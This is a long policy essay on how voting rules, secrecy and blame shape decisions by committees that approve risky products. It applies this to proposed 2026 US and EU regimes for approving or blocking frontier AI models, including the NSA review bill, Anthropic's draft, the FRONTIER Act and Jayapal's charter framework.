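Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 frontier models are safe, and that each reviewer approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. These invented numbers illustrate how much the outcome depends on the committee's voting rule.

| Approvals needed | Safe models approved | Dangerous models approved | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 models | Wrongful approvals per 1,000 models |
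|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% | 90 | 20 |
| Both of two | 81% | 4% | 171 | 4 |
| Either of two | 99% | 36% | 9 | 36 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% | 25 | 10 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 244 | 1 |

Adding a second reviewer reduces one type of error and increases the other. Which type falls depends on whether both must approve or either can approve alone. A majority of three makes fewer errors of both types than a single reviewer, but requires three reviews.

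Whether a committee should require more agreement depends on how bad each kind of error is. Requiring all three members to approve, instead of two of three, would stop about 10 more dangerous models but also block about 219 more safe ones. That would be worthwhile only if a dangerous model did at least 23 times as much harm as a safe one did good. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would easily do that much harm, but one that helped with petty fraud might not. Sah and Stiglitz also showed that a larger committee should require more approvals, though fewer than one extra for each added member.

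Reviewers can work one after another instead of all at once. If a junior reviewer sends her chief only the models she approves, the results are the same as when two reviewers must both approve, but the chief has 830 models to examine instead of 1,000. He never sees the 170 she refused, 90 of which are safe. If fear of blame makes her too cautious, nobody above her is likely to notice.

A right of appeal works the other way, because the second reviewer sees only the refusals. It would let through 81 of the 90 safe models that the first reviewer refused, along with another 16 dangerous ones. In an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the same economists thought that organisations where any one unit can approve a project would do better under the more plausible conditions. They were writing about economic projects in general, where a bad project usually does far less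 harm than a catastrophe.

These results also assume that the voting rule determines the outcome. In universities, committees recommend professors for promotion, but administrators make the final decision. Perri (2014), in *Economics of Promotion & Tenure Committees*, found that two committees can be more lenient than one if the administration is likely enough to approve candidates on whom the committees disagree. With the numbers above, an agency head who approved 80% of split cases would let through about 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, more of both than a single reviewer would.

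### Shared evidence and second-guessing

The table treats the reviewers' mistakes as independent, but they rarely are. Two reviewers who read the same file from the developer will both miss anything the file omits, just as no FAA engineer had the simulator result that Boeing had not shared.

Suppose that one dangerous model in ten comes with a misleading test result that would fool any reviewer. If each reviewer still approves 20% of dangerous models overall, and their other mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both approve about 11% of them, compared with 4% if all their mistakes were independent. Adding more reviewers would hardly help. Ten reviewers who all had to agree would still approve about 10%, while ten fully independent reviewers would approve about one in ten million. An authority that wants a useful second opinion therefore needs to commission a second set of tests, or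 at least give the second reviewer evidence that the first didn't see.

Reviewers may also adjust their votes to what they expect from their colleagues. *Is Diversity (Un)Biased?*, a study of committees that choose which drug projects to fund, illustrates this with a three-member panel that must be unanimous to approve a project. A member's vote matters only if the other two vote yes, so she has to consider what she could infer from their approval.

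Consider a reviewer on a committee of three who doubts a model that the other two have approved. Each reviewer is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe model as a dangerous one (0.9 against 0.2), so the two approvals multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 20. Her own doubts divide those odds by eight, because a reviewer is eight times as likely to find fault with a dangerous model as with a safe one (0.8 against 0.1). The odds that the model is safe are now about 2.5 times what they were before anyone examined it, and she might sensibly approve it despite her doubts. But if all three reason this way, each is relying on approvals that the others gave for the same reason, and the committee may pass a model that every member privately distrusted.

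Sah and Stiglitz tested whether committee members would vote strategically by comparing voting with the evidence to voting against it. They found that members would follow the evidence under any voting rule, provided that they approve good projects at least half the time and bad ones at most half the time. But they assumed that all members want the committee to make the best decision. A reviewer who fears blame also wants to avoid being on record as having approved a model that causes a disaster.

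When two reviewers must both sign an approval, each may relax because the other has to sign too. If each relaxed reviewer independently approves 45% of dangerous models, together they approve just over 20%, about the same as one careful reviewer. Under the same rule, each may instead become so worried about signing a bad approval that she approves only 70% of safe models, in which case the pair approves 49%.

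Sah and Stiglitz ended by remarking that the more important a decision is, the more people have to approve it and the less any one of them matters. They thought this might explain why even people in high positions feel that they decide very little. A member of a large approval committee could tell an inquiry that they had decided very little, and it would be partly true.

### NASA, the FDA and the Challenger launch

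Political scientists had long argued that duplication makes government more reliable, as a second engine does for an aircraft. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended the idea to cover two kinds of error, launching an unsafe flight and delaying a safe one, and applied it to NASA before and after the 1986 shuttle disaster. An extra office that can stop a launch prevents some disasters but delays some safe flights. An extra office that can authorise a launch by itself reduces those delays but lets some unsafe flights go ahead, so an agency that adds backup has to know which error it wants to reduce.

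Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* compares NASA with the FDA, particularly its handling of new AIDS drugs. Political superiors tell both agencies not to delay important technology but also expect them to prevent any major accident. The book treats an agency's structure and its political incentives together, which makes sense because an agency structured for caution can still make a reckless decision if everyone in it is under pressure.

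On the night before the shuttle Challenger launched, for example, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. According to Vice's *How mistakes were made*, the engineer Roger Boisjoly remembered a NASA manager saying he was "appalled" by this advice. Boisjoly told the presidential inquiry that the engineers had been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when such reviews normally required the opposite. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private, took thirty, and voted to reverse the engineers' recommendation. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

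The contractor's agreement was supposed to be an additional safeguard. But a reviewer who can't refuse approves every dangerous project that reaches her, so if the other reviewer approves 20% of dangerous projects, 20% still get through. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the inquiry also found that NASA's own safety offices had lost staff, depended on the managers they were meant to check, and were missing from critical discussions.

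### Punishing the person who delegated

Weaver described passing the buck as a way for politicians to escape blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether it works by having students in Zurich play for money instead of asking their opinions. Each group of four had 20 points to divide. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first two players 9 points each and the other two 1 each. He could also leave the choice to the second player, who profited equally from the unfair split. Afterwards, one of the other two could give up a point to take away up to seven from the rest of the group.

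In one variation, the first player could delegate only to a die with a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. In the other, he could choose the fair split or delegate, but couldn't choose the unfair split himself.

| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
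| He delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| He could only be fair or delegate, and the second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| He delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to another person cut the first player's punishment by about 70%. Total punishment hardly changed, so the blame mostly moved to the person who made the final choice. Leaving the decision to the die protected players less. They lost more than twice as many points as players who delegated to a person, though fewer than the 4.64 points lost by players in the same version who chose the unfair split themselves.

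The players seem to have understood this. When nobody could punish them, 17% delegated, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Delegating also earned the most points, an expected 5.93 against 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being unfair. In a version with ten rounds, the pattern of punishment stayed the same, while delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

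An approver who hands a decision to an expert panel could also expect less blame, though the game differs from her job in important ways. The players were punishing greed, and they knew exactly which split would hurt them, whereas an approver usually gains nothing from the harm and may have made an honest mistake. Her critics may also ask why she chose that panel, but the first player could not choose a deputy.

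The die experiment is relevant to rules under which a product is approved automatically when a deadline passes. An official who lets the deadline pass may escape some blame, but if the public reacts as these students did, she would escape more by delegating the decision to another person.

### Who gets the blame inside a committee

People who want to blame a committee have to divide the blame among its members, often without knowing how each one voted. Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson studied how people do this in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*. In each round of their first experiment, a committee of five participants divided about £25 between themselves and the other participants. The members' voting shares ranged from nearly equal to a distribution in which one member held 53%. A randomly chosen member proposed a division, which needed at least 51% of the votes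 to pass. The participants outside the committee then each had 30 points they could use to reduce the members' earnings, at no cost to themselves.

The 96 participants played 20 rounds in each session. They learned how the committee had divided the money and that a majority had approved the division, but not who had voted for it. When the division was unfair, they mostly punished the member who had proposed it and the member with the most votes. There was only weak evidence that they punished members in proportion to their votes or singled out those who could block a proposal.

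In a second experiment, participants still punished the proposer most, even when the money would have been shared equally if the committee had failed to agree. In a third experiment, run online, people said the proposer had the most influence over the result.

Secret votes would protect some members of an approval panel much better than others. The official who drafts the recommendation, and perhaps the one who chairs the panel, would still be easy to blame, as the European Commission found when it drafted decisions on genetically modified crops. Members of an AI panel might therefore compete to avoid writing the first draft.

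When committee members vote in turn, outsiders can identify who cast the deciding vote. *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* describes an earlier experiment with three voters, in which people punished the deciding voter significantly more than the others. *Blame and praise Responsibility attribution patterns in decision chains* (2024) used five voters and let people reward as well as punish them. The responsibility people assigned to each voter again depended mostly on how that person voted and whether the vote was decisive. A member who wants to avoid blame would therefore prefer to vote early, or after the result is certain.

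Job titles may matter too. *Attribution of responsibility for corrupt decisions* (2024), an experiment on bribery, found that judgments depended more on whether someone was labelled a citizen or a public official than on whether that person had proposed the bribe or accepted it. If this holds outside bribery, a civil servant who sits on a panel with university scientists may get more than her share of the blame, regardless of who persuaded whom.

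### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates has long published how each member votes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, it disclosed that its staff had also kept transcripts of the meetings, which most members had not realised. It then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. The change therefore exposed only what members said before they voted.

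Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) compared the discussions before and after, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the interest rates proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Members rarely voted against a chairman, so spoken objections were often the only sign that somebody had doubts.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) studied the same change with software that sorts speech into topics. They compared new members, who had more to prove, with experienced ones. After 1993, the new members came to the discussion of the economy better prepared, covering more topics and citing more data. In the discussion of where to set interest rates, they asked fewer questions, joined in less and talked more like Greenspan. The researchers judged that the new members' contributions became more informative on balance.

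Greenspan's standing rose during the 1990s, which may explain some of the deference that Meade and Stasavage found. Hansen and his colleagues partly avoid this problem, because Greenspan's standing should have affected new and experienced members alike, unless newcomers were more in awe of him.

A panel reviewing AI models would benefit from more preparation, but more deference could be dangerous. If evaluators' words will later appear under their names, the person most likely to keep quiet is a junior evaluator who suspects a problem with a model but can't yet prove it. An inquiry would then find fewer written warnings.

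### Why the European Central Bank keeps its votes secret

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. Its governing council, made up of a six-member executive board and the heads of those countries' central banks, does not publish how each member votes. In 1999 Willem Buiter, who sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, attacked this secrecy. His own committee published each member's vote, and he thought citizens couldn't hold the ECB's decision-makers to account without the same information.

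Otmar Issing, the ECB's first chief economist, replied that publishing votes would expose the national governors to pressure at home. They are supposed to set rates for the whole euro area, but national authorities appoint and can often reappoint them. If the Italian governor voted to raise rates during an Italian recession, politicians in Rome would ask for an explanation. Newspapers would also treat every vote as a contest between countries. Issing argued that the council should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them collectively.

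He treats secrecy as protection from one particular audience. That protection fails if the audience can find out how members voted by other means, as it often can. When the council agreed in September 2012 to buy the bonds of indebted countries, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told reporters that one member had disagreed but didn't say who. Reporters could easily work it out, because the head of Germany's central bank, Jens Weidmann, had been opposing the idea in public for weeks. Since 2015 the ECB has published accounts of its meetings that give the arguments without naming who made them.

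An authority for AI models could use Issing's argument if its members came from different departments or countries. A member from the commerce department who voted to hold back an important company's model might need protection from her minister. But her minister is also best placed to ask her privately how she voted.

### Simultaneous votes at the FDA

The FDA's advisory committees used to vote aloud, one member at a time. The agency moved to simultaneous voting in the late 2000s because it was concerned that early votes were influencing later ones. Members now usually vote by pressing a button. The agency then reads out each member's name and vote, and members explain their reasons.

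When panel members vote one after another, the early votes can influence the later ones. A reviewer who has doubts about a model, but has just heard two colleagues approve it, could reasonably conclude that they are more likely to be right than she is. If she approves it too, the fourth member hears three approvals and has even less reason to trust her own doubts. The panel may end up unanimous even though only the first two votes reflected anyone's independent opinion. If members vote simultaneously, each has to decide before hearing the others' votes.

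The FDA keeps advisory committee members' votes secret only while secrecy helps them think for themselves. No member is seen to cast the deciding vote, but each remains answerable for her own. This method can't remove pressure that starts before the meeting, since members know their votes will be made public by name within minutes. The committee's advice also doesn't bind the FDA, which approved aducanumab against its committee's advice.

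### Reviewers who want to look clever

A public vote can expose an official to blame, but it can also improve her reputation. Gilat Levy (2007) analysed committees whose members want outsiders to think they are able experts. She found that when votes are secret, members tend to go along with the bias already built into the decision. For instance, if a reform needs more than a simple majority, they vote against reforms more often than they otherwise would. Publishing the votes makes reforms more likely to pass, because members can get credit for having the confidence to depart from expectations.

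If a model's release requires broad agreement, secret votes would therefore add to the caution that this rule already creates. Public votes would encourage some members to approve models they might otherwise have refused, partly to look independent and partly from conviction. However, Levy also concluded that a secret committee can make better decisions than an open one if it uses a suitable voting rule.

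Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes (2018) studied committees that hold a discussion before voting. In their model, some members have better information than others, and all want to appear well informed. They compared committees that kept everything secret with committees that disclosed only the votes and committees that disclosed both the votes and the discussion, then tested the model's predictions in a laboratory. Disclosure made members worse at pooling their information, both in discussion and in voting, although the laboratory participants shared more than the model had predicted.

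This could happen on an AI panel. An evaluator who found the test results confusing would help her colleagues by admitting it, but if outsiders will read the discussion, she has a reason to sound certain, and the others may assume she understands the results. Neither theory gives much weight to the fear of losing a job over a disaster, which may matter more to an approver than looking clever.

### When secrecy favours approval

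In the first example earlier, an approver who cared only about blame refused any model with more than about a 0.55% chance of serious harm. Suppose a secret vote makes it ten times harder to trace either error to her, whether approving a harmful model or refusing a safe one. Her expected penalties for both fall to a tenth, but the ratio between them stays the same, so her threshold doesn't change and her decisions are no better balanced. She also has much less reason to read the file carefully.

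Secrecy has a different effect when it hides one error better than the other. Suppose harm becomes ten times harder to trace to her, while the developer can still find out who wanted to block its model. Her threshold rises to about 5.3%, as it did when people began to notice refusals. She becomes more permissive only because the developer can learn more about her vote than the public can.

The same thing happens if her superiors can see votes that the public can't. A president who wants quick releases can still punish her for a refusal, while the victims of a wrongful approval can't find out that she voted for it. If her superiors wanted caution instead, the same secrecy would make her more cautious.

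The result of a secret ballot can also reveal how members voted. If approval requires every member to agree, an approval shows that everyone voted for it, while a refusal shows only that at least one member objected. Secrecy under a unanimity rule therefore makes members less afraid of being blamed for a wrongful refusal, but not for a wrongful approval. If any one member can approve a model, the opposite is true, because a refusal shows that everyone voted no, while an approval could have come from anyone. Under majority rule, a secret vote gives some protection to members on both sides.

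When approval must be unanimous, publishing the votes puts more pressure on members who refuse than on those who approve. If four members approve a model and one blocks it, the developer knows whom to complain about. The member who blocks it needs more courage than any of the other four, though she may be the only one who noticed the danger.

Collective responsibility would give that member some protection, because her colleagues would have to defend the refusal with her. It would also reduce the fear of wrongful approval for everyone except the chair and the official who made the proposal. Legislators could still hold the panel to account by questioning or replacing all its members, but they may hesitate to dismiss five people for a mistake they suspect only two of them made.

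Keeping reviewers anonymous protects them from angry developers and from friendly ones that might offer them jobs. But it also makes them less careful unless someone inside the agency compares their judgments with later outcomes. The agency could keep each reviewer's signed opinion on file, so that it could identify careless reviewers without naming them publicly.

Delayed publication would affect the two fears differently, because punishment for a refusal usually comes sooner than punishment for a wrongful approval. If an authority published its members' votes and reasons after, say, two years, a member who voted no would be hard to identify while the developer was still angry, though leaks could expose her. A member who voted yes would know that investigators could eventually read her reasons. The main drawback is that a panel could keep approving dangerous models for two years before outsiders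 learned which members were responsible.

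## Proposed approval rules for frontier models

Most of the American proposals of 2026 would have an intelligence agency, a cabinet secretary, a federal judge or a new licensing authority decide whether a frontier model can be released, rather than putting the question to a panel's vote. They differ on what should happen to a model if nobody decides in time.

None of these proposals was law at the start of December. Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under the new Democratic majorities. Lau and colleagues put those majorities at 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, short of the 67 and 290 votes needed to override a veto. According to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, Trump has publicly opposed laws that restrict the AI industry.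 Any approval law passed before 2029 will therefore need either his signature or many Republican votes.

### Release when the deadline passes

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do this and could extend the review once by another 30.

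In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government failed to finish the review in time, the developer could release it without them, according to MeriTalk. This kind of rule is called "deemed approval". The combined 60 days happen to match the period Frances Kelsey had for reviewing thalidomide. Kelsey could restart that period by asking for more evidence, but the NSA would get only one extension.

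An NSA official who doubted a model would have to put her doubts into recommendations. The developer would complain if they were demanding. If they were mild and the model did harm, investigators would read them as proof that she had asked for too little. She could avoid both problems by letting the deadline pass. She would have to explain the delay, but she could probably blame a staff shortage.

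The NSA might really be short of review capacity, because developers would also have to submit models they had substantially modified, and they modify them often. If six developers each submit a new or modified model every two months, the NSA will have 36 to review each year. If it can run four reviews at once and each takes 60 days, it will finish about 24. The other 12 models could go on sale without a completed review, even if every reviewer worked hard. If NSA staff behave as Carpenter found that FDA staff did, they may also rush some of the 24 reviews.

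Gottheimer argues that the bill is needed because voluntary testing, which is all the June 2 order provides, can't replace a mandatory check. He says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he presents the reviews as a way to "win the race the right way".

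The default rule also has a defence unrelated to protecting officials. An authority with no deadline can block a product without giving a reason, as Pioneer learned when the European Commission left the approval of its maize undecided. With a firm deadline, a developer knows that within two months it will have either permission or a list of things to fix. The deadline also gives the NSA a reason to look first at whatever worries it most.

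House leaders sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee with less than two months of the session left, so it will almost certainly lapse. On November 17, Gottheimer talked about passing AI legislation in the House during the next Congress, when his party will control the agenda.

### A judge who must agree to stop a model

Anthropic has proposed making a model much harder to stop. In October, Politico reported that the company had been quietly showing lawmakers its own draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop the release or use of a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster, one that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The disaster would also have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape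 their developers' control.

The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model. The draft bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use.

Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would issue the warnings. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. An official who received such a report and did nothing could not later say that nobody had foreseen the harm. If the evaluator described a serious danger but didn't call it imminent, the official could say she had no grounds for going to court. Who was exposed to blame would therefore depend on the evaluator's wording, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired again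 has a commercial reason to avoid the word "imminent".

Anthropic has an obvious interest in these terms. In June, Commerce forced the company to take two models offline on evidence that Anthropic considered minor. Under the draft, Commerce would first have had to persuade a judge with that evidence, and the threshold would have been hard to reach. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that nothing in the AI companies' recent incident reports involved $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Although the bill would make such orders harder to obtain, it would also require Anthropic and its largest competitors to test their models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers.

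The bar on other agencies might achieve less than it appears to. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, and the reported terms don't clearly forbid such requests.

The draft develops ideas from Anthropic's (2026) *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, which offered lawmakers several ways to restrain an agency. One would let the agency impose a restriction immediately to prevent an imminent catastrophe, but the restriction would expire unless a court upheld it within a set period. Another, "cabined discretion", would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. It could act only on listed violations, such as a developer skipping a required evaluation or an evaluator finding a significant risk of catastrophe. This would protect officials almost completely from blame for inaction, because the law would have barred them from using their own judgment.

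In the same document, Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if it enacted a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposed. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Whether the draft meets Anthropic's condition is debatable, because its procedure for blocking a model is among the more restrained options in the framework.

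Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced that bill in the summer, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Crowell & Moring report that it would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use if he found an "imminent catastrophic risk". He could do so without first persuading a judge, so no judge would share the blame if the order turned out to be a mistake. Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The Frontier Act*, 2026), giving someone a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so testers could examine a model, and perhaps write a warning, before its developer had deployed it.

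The events of 2026 are a good argument for Anthropic's court procedure. When Commerce issued its June order, the company called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts", according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. Federal judges serve for life, so a president can't dismiss one by email the way Trump dismissed Hanson from the nuclear commission. Under the court procedure, the government would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration, and developers would get the same hearing whether or not officials liked them.

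The drawback is that the worst risks from a frontier model may be unlikely ones. A model with a 1% chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people has an expected death toll of 1,000. A judge might still decide that a harm with a 1% chance of happening isn't imminent, and let the developer release the model.

Baker Botts described the bill on November 5 as an early, private draft that was competing with several other proposals.

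### Federal approval and company charters

On October 1, Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman from Washington state, released a framework for approving high-risk AI systems. A developer would have to show in an isolated government testing facility that its system was safe, then get federal approval before release. If nobody decided, the system would stay off the market by default. Federal inspectors could also order a company to shut down a system already in use.

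Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposal, the AI company itself would need a federal charter, modelled on those of American banks, and would have to have it reapproved every ten years. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would have to approve the larger ones, which include every leading American developer.

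Members of Congress would probably hate casting those votes. After a disaster, an opponent could use a member's vote for a charter in campaign advertisements, but voting against the charter would mean voting to close a large employer. When Congress voted in 1832 to renew the charter of one powerful company, the Second Bank of the United States, President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal and the bank became a central issue in that year's election. Weaver's account of base closures suggests that legislators would soon look for a commission to make the decision for them.

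The framework would also require company executives to sign statements on safety and compliance every three months, under penalty of perjury. If an approved model did harm, an official could then argue that the company had sworn it was following the rules. Charter fees would fund the charter authority, much as fees from drug companies partly fund the FDA, so closing down a large developer might reduce the authority's income.

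*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) argues that AI harms can spread too fast for later enforcement to stop, and that fines don't repair the damage or deter companies from repeating it. This argument for approval before release is strongest for models with published weights, because no authority can recall them.

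The argument is less convincing for some of the framework's other conditions. Companies would have to give a union representative a seat on the board, stay out of search and social media, and avoid owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. These may be good policies, but they would let officials close a company down for many reasons that have little to do with whether its latest model is dangerous.

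On November 28, Broadband Breakfast reported that the charter plan was still a framework and that Jayapal had not introduced it as a bill. The plan doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

### The Senate draft

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that would give the government more direct power than Anthropic's draft would. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported the bill's terms as unnamed Senate aides described them to Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would owe the public a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block some models that it judged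 unsafe, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court.

The senators were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A Secretary who had asked for and accepted that proof would find it hard to claim later that the model's safety was entirely the company's responsibility.

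Under the Senate draft, an official could block a model and wait for the developer to sue. Anthropic's draft would require the official to sue, and the model would stay available until she won. The difference matters because American judges often defer to the government on national security. A developer might also accept changes it thinks unnecessary rather than sue, because a lawsuit would take longer than the model stays competitive.

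The duty of care would make sense even if officials had no incentive to avoid blame. A developer usually knows more about its model than any official can learn in a month. A general duty would give the developer a reason to keep looking for dangers after release, including kinds that legislators hadn't thought to list.

The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. The Republicans then lost the Senate, so from January Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will no longer chair the committee.

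### Systems without a routine approver

A legislature can also regulate frontier models without asking an official to approve each one. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets a developer put a general-purpose model on the market without first getting approval. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the dangers, and report serious incidents.

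The Commission can evaluate such a model and ask its developer to reduce the risks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these powers to start in August 2026.

Member governments don't vote on individual models, so they can't deadlock and leave the decision to the Commission, as they do with modified crops. The Commission doesn't authorise models either, so if one did harm, critics would have to blame it for failing to act, which people tend to judge less severely. But if it restricted a popular American model, it alone would be responsible for the decision. It therefore has a reason to keep asking for information, unless the Act's panel of independent scientists has sent it a formal alert about the model, which would make further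 delay hard to excuse.

The European approach lets people benefit from models immediately and lets the Commission judge them partly on how they behave in real use. Its weakness is that the Commission may not learn that a model is dangerous until it has injured or killed people, or until the developer has published the weights.

A law can also apply to companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a regulator should cover large developers, which it could identify by their annual spending on AI research or computing. They think any rule based on a technical property of a model will soon be out of date. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which got better answers by spending longer on each question.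 Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

Even measuring a model's computing against the threshold is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computing used for a failed training run or for producing artificial training data. Developers could choose whichever answer kept a model just under the limit. An official who wanted to avoid a decision could do the same and say that the rules didn't cover the model, an excuse she couldn't use if the law covered everything the company did.

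If the rules regulated companies instead of individual models, officials would mostly check how a developer tests and protects its models, so they might never have signed an approval for a model that caused harm. They could still be blamed for weak supervision, as bank supervisors are. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the weaknesses they had found. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the rules should be, so a legislature could adopt their idea and still require approval for the riskiest models.

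Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-led body. His company would presumably influence its standards and be subject to them. There is a precedent in the nuclear industry, where American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island. They did so to inspect one another's plants, because another accident would have hurt them all. An AI body could hire specialists the government can't afford and revise its tests much faster than an agency can revise a regulation.

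An industry body would also put some distance between officials and the decision. If a model it approved caused harm, people would probably blame the developer and the body before blaming the government that had trusted them. Refusing a model would be awkward, because the developer could say its competitors had kept its product off the market.

### Who decides, and what happens if nobody does

The table compares the designs that would give a public authority some power over a particular model. The entries marked "probably" are inferences, mostly from general American law, under which companies can usually challenge an agency's decision in court.

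| Design | Who can stop a model | Standard | Whose name is on the decision | If nobody decides | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | The model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Probably the NSA's | The developer can release the model after the deadline | Probably a federal court |
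| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Commerce's on the request, the judge's on the order | The developer can release it | Probably an appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary's | The developer can release it | Probably a federal court |
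| Charter framework | The federal authorities that test high-risk systems | The developer must show that the system is safe | Probably the charter authority's | The system stays off the market | Probably a federal court |
| Senate draft | The government, with powers still under discussion | The government judges the model unsafe | Unsettled | Probably the developer can release it | A federal court |
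| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | The Commission's | The developer can release it | The EU's courts |

Only the charter framework clearly keeps a model off the market for as long as officials do nothing. The American AI Security Act blocks it for at most 60 days.

### One disputed model under three rules

Suppose an American company has finished a model that government testers believe would give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. An evaluator hired by the company replies that the same help is available in published papers. Both have run careful tests, and neither can prove the other wrong. No such case has gone through any of these procedures, so what follows is inference from how officials, companies and the public behaved in other fields.

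#### A named approver

Under this rule, the law gives one commissioner the job of approving or refusing the model, and the company can't release it until she signs. The charter framework comes closest to this, although it may not put one person in charge.

If an official approves a model despite a warning from testers and somebody uses it to start an outbreak, investigators will find her signature in the same file as the warning. She can say the company's evaluator disagreed with the testers, but she chose which report to believe. The company will get much of the blame too. Her superiors can dismiss her and say they have dealt with the problem.

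If the official refuses approval and a Chinese company releases a similar model a month later, the American developer will tell its customers who was responsible for holding its product back, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. She can point to the testers' warning, but that will help her less with each month the Chinese model does no obvious harm. If the Chinese model does cause an outbreak, she will have been right, but Americans may die too, and her critics may say an American model would have helped find a treatment.

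An official who must personally approve or refuse a frontier model risks heavy blame either way, so asking for another round of tests will look attractive to her. That would keep the model off the market without putting a refusal on her record. Her exposure to blame also benefits the public, because people know whom to question and she has a strong reason to read the file herself.

#### Deemed approval

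Under a rule that gave the NSA 60 days to review a model, the company could release the model after that even if the review wasn't finished. If the NSA did finish, the company carried out every recommendation, and the model still caused harm, people could blame the NSA for asking too little, and the company could say that it had done everything the government wanted.

If the NSA missed the deadline, it would be much harder to say who had approved the model. The NSA's director could say that he never approved it and blame the workload, and members of Congress could be asked why they wrote a rule that allowed the release of unreviewed models. The company would probably take most of the blame, because it chose to release the model while the testers still had doubts. But if the testers had put their warning in writing and it leaked, the missed deadline would look like a decision to allow the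 release.

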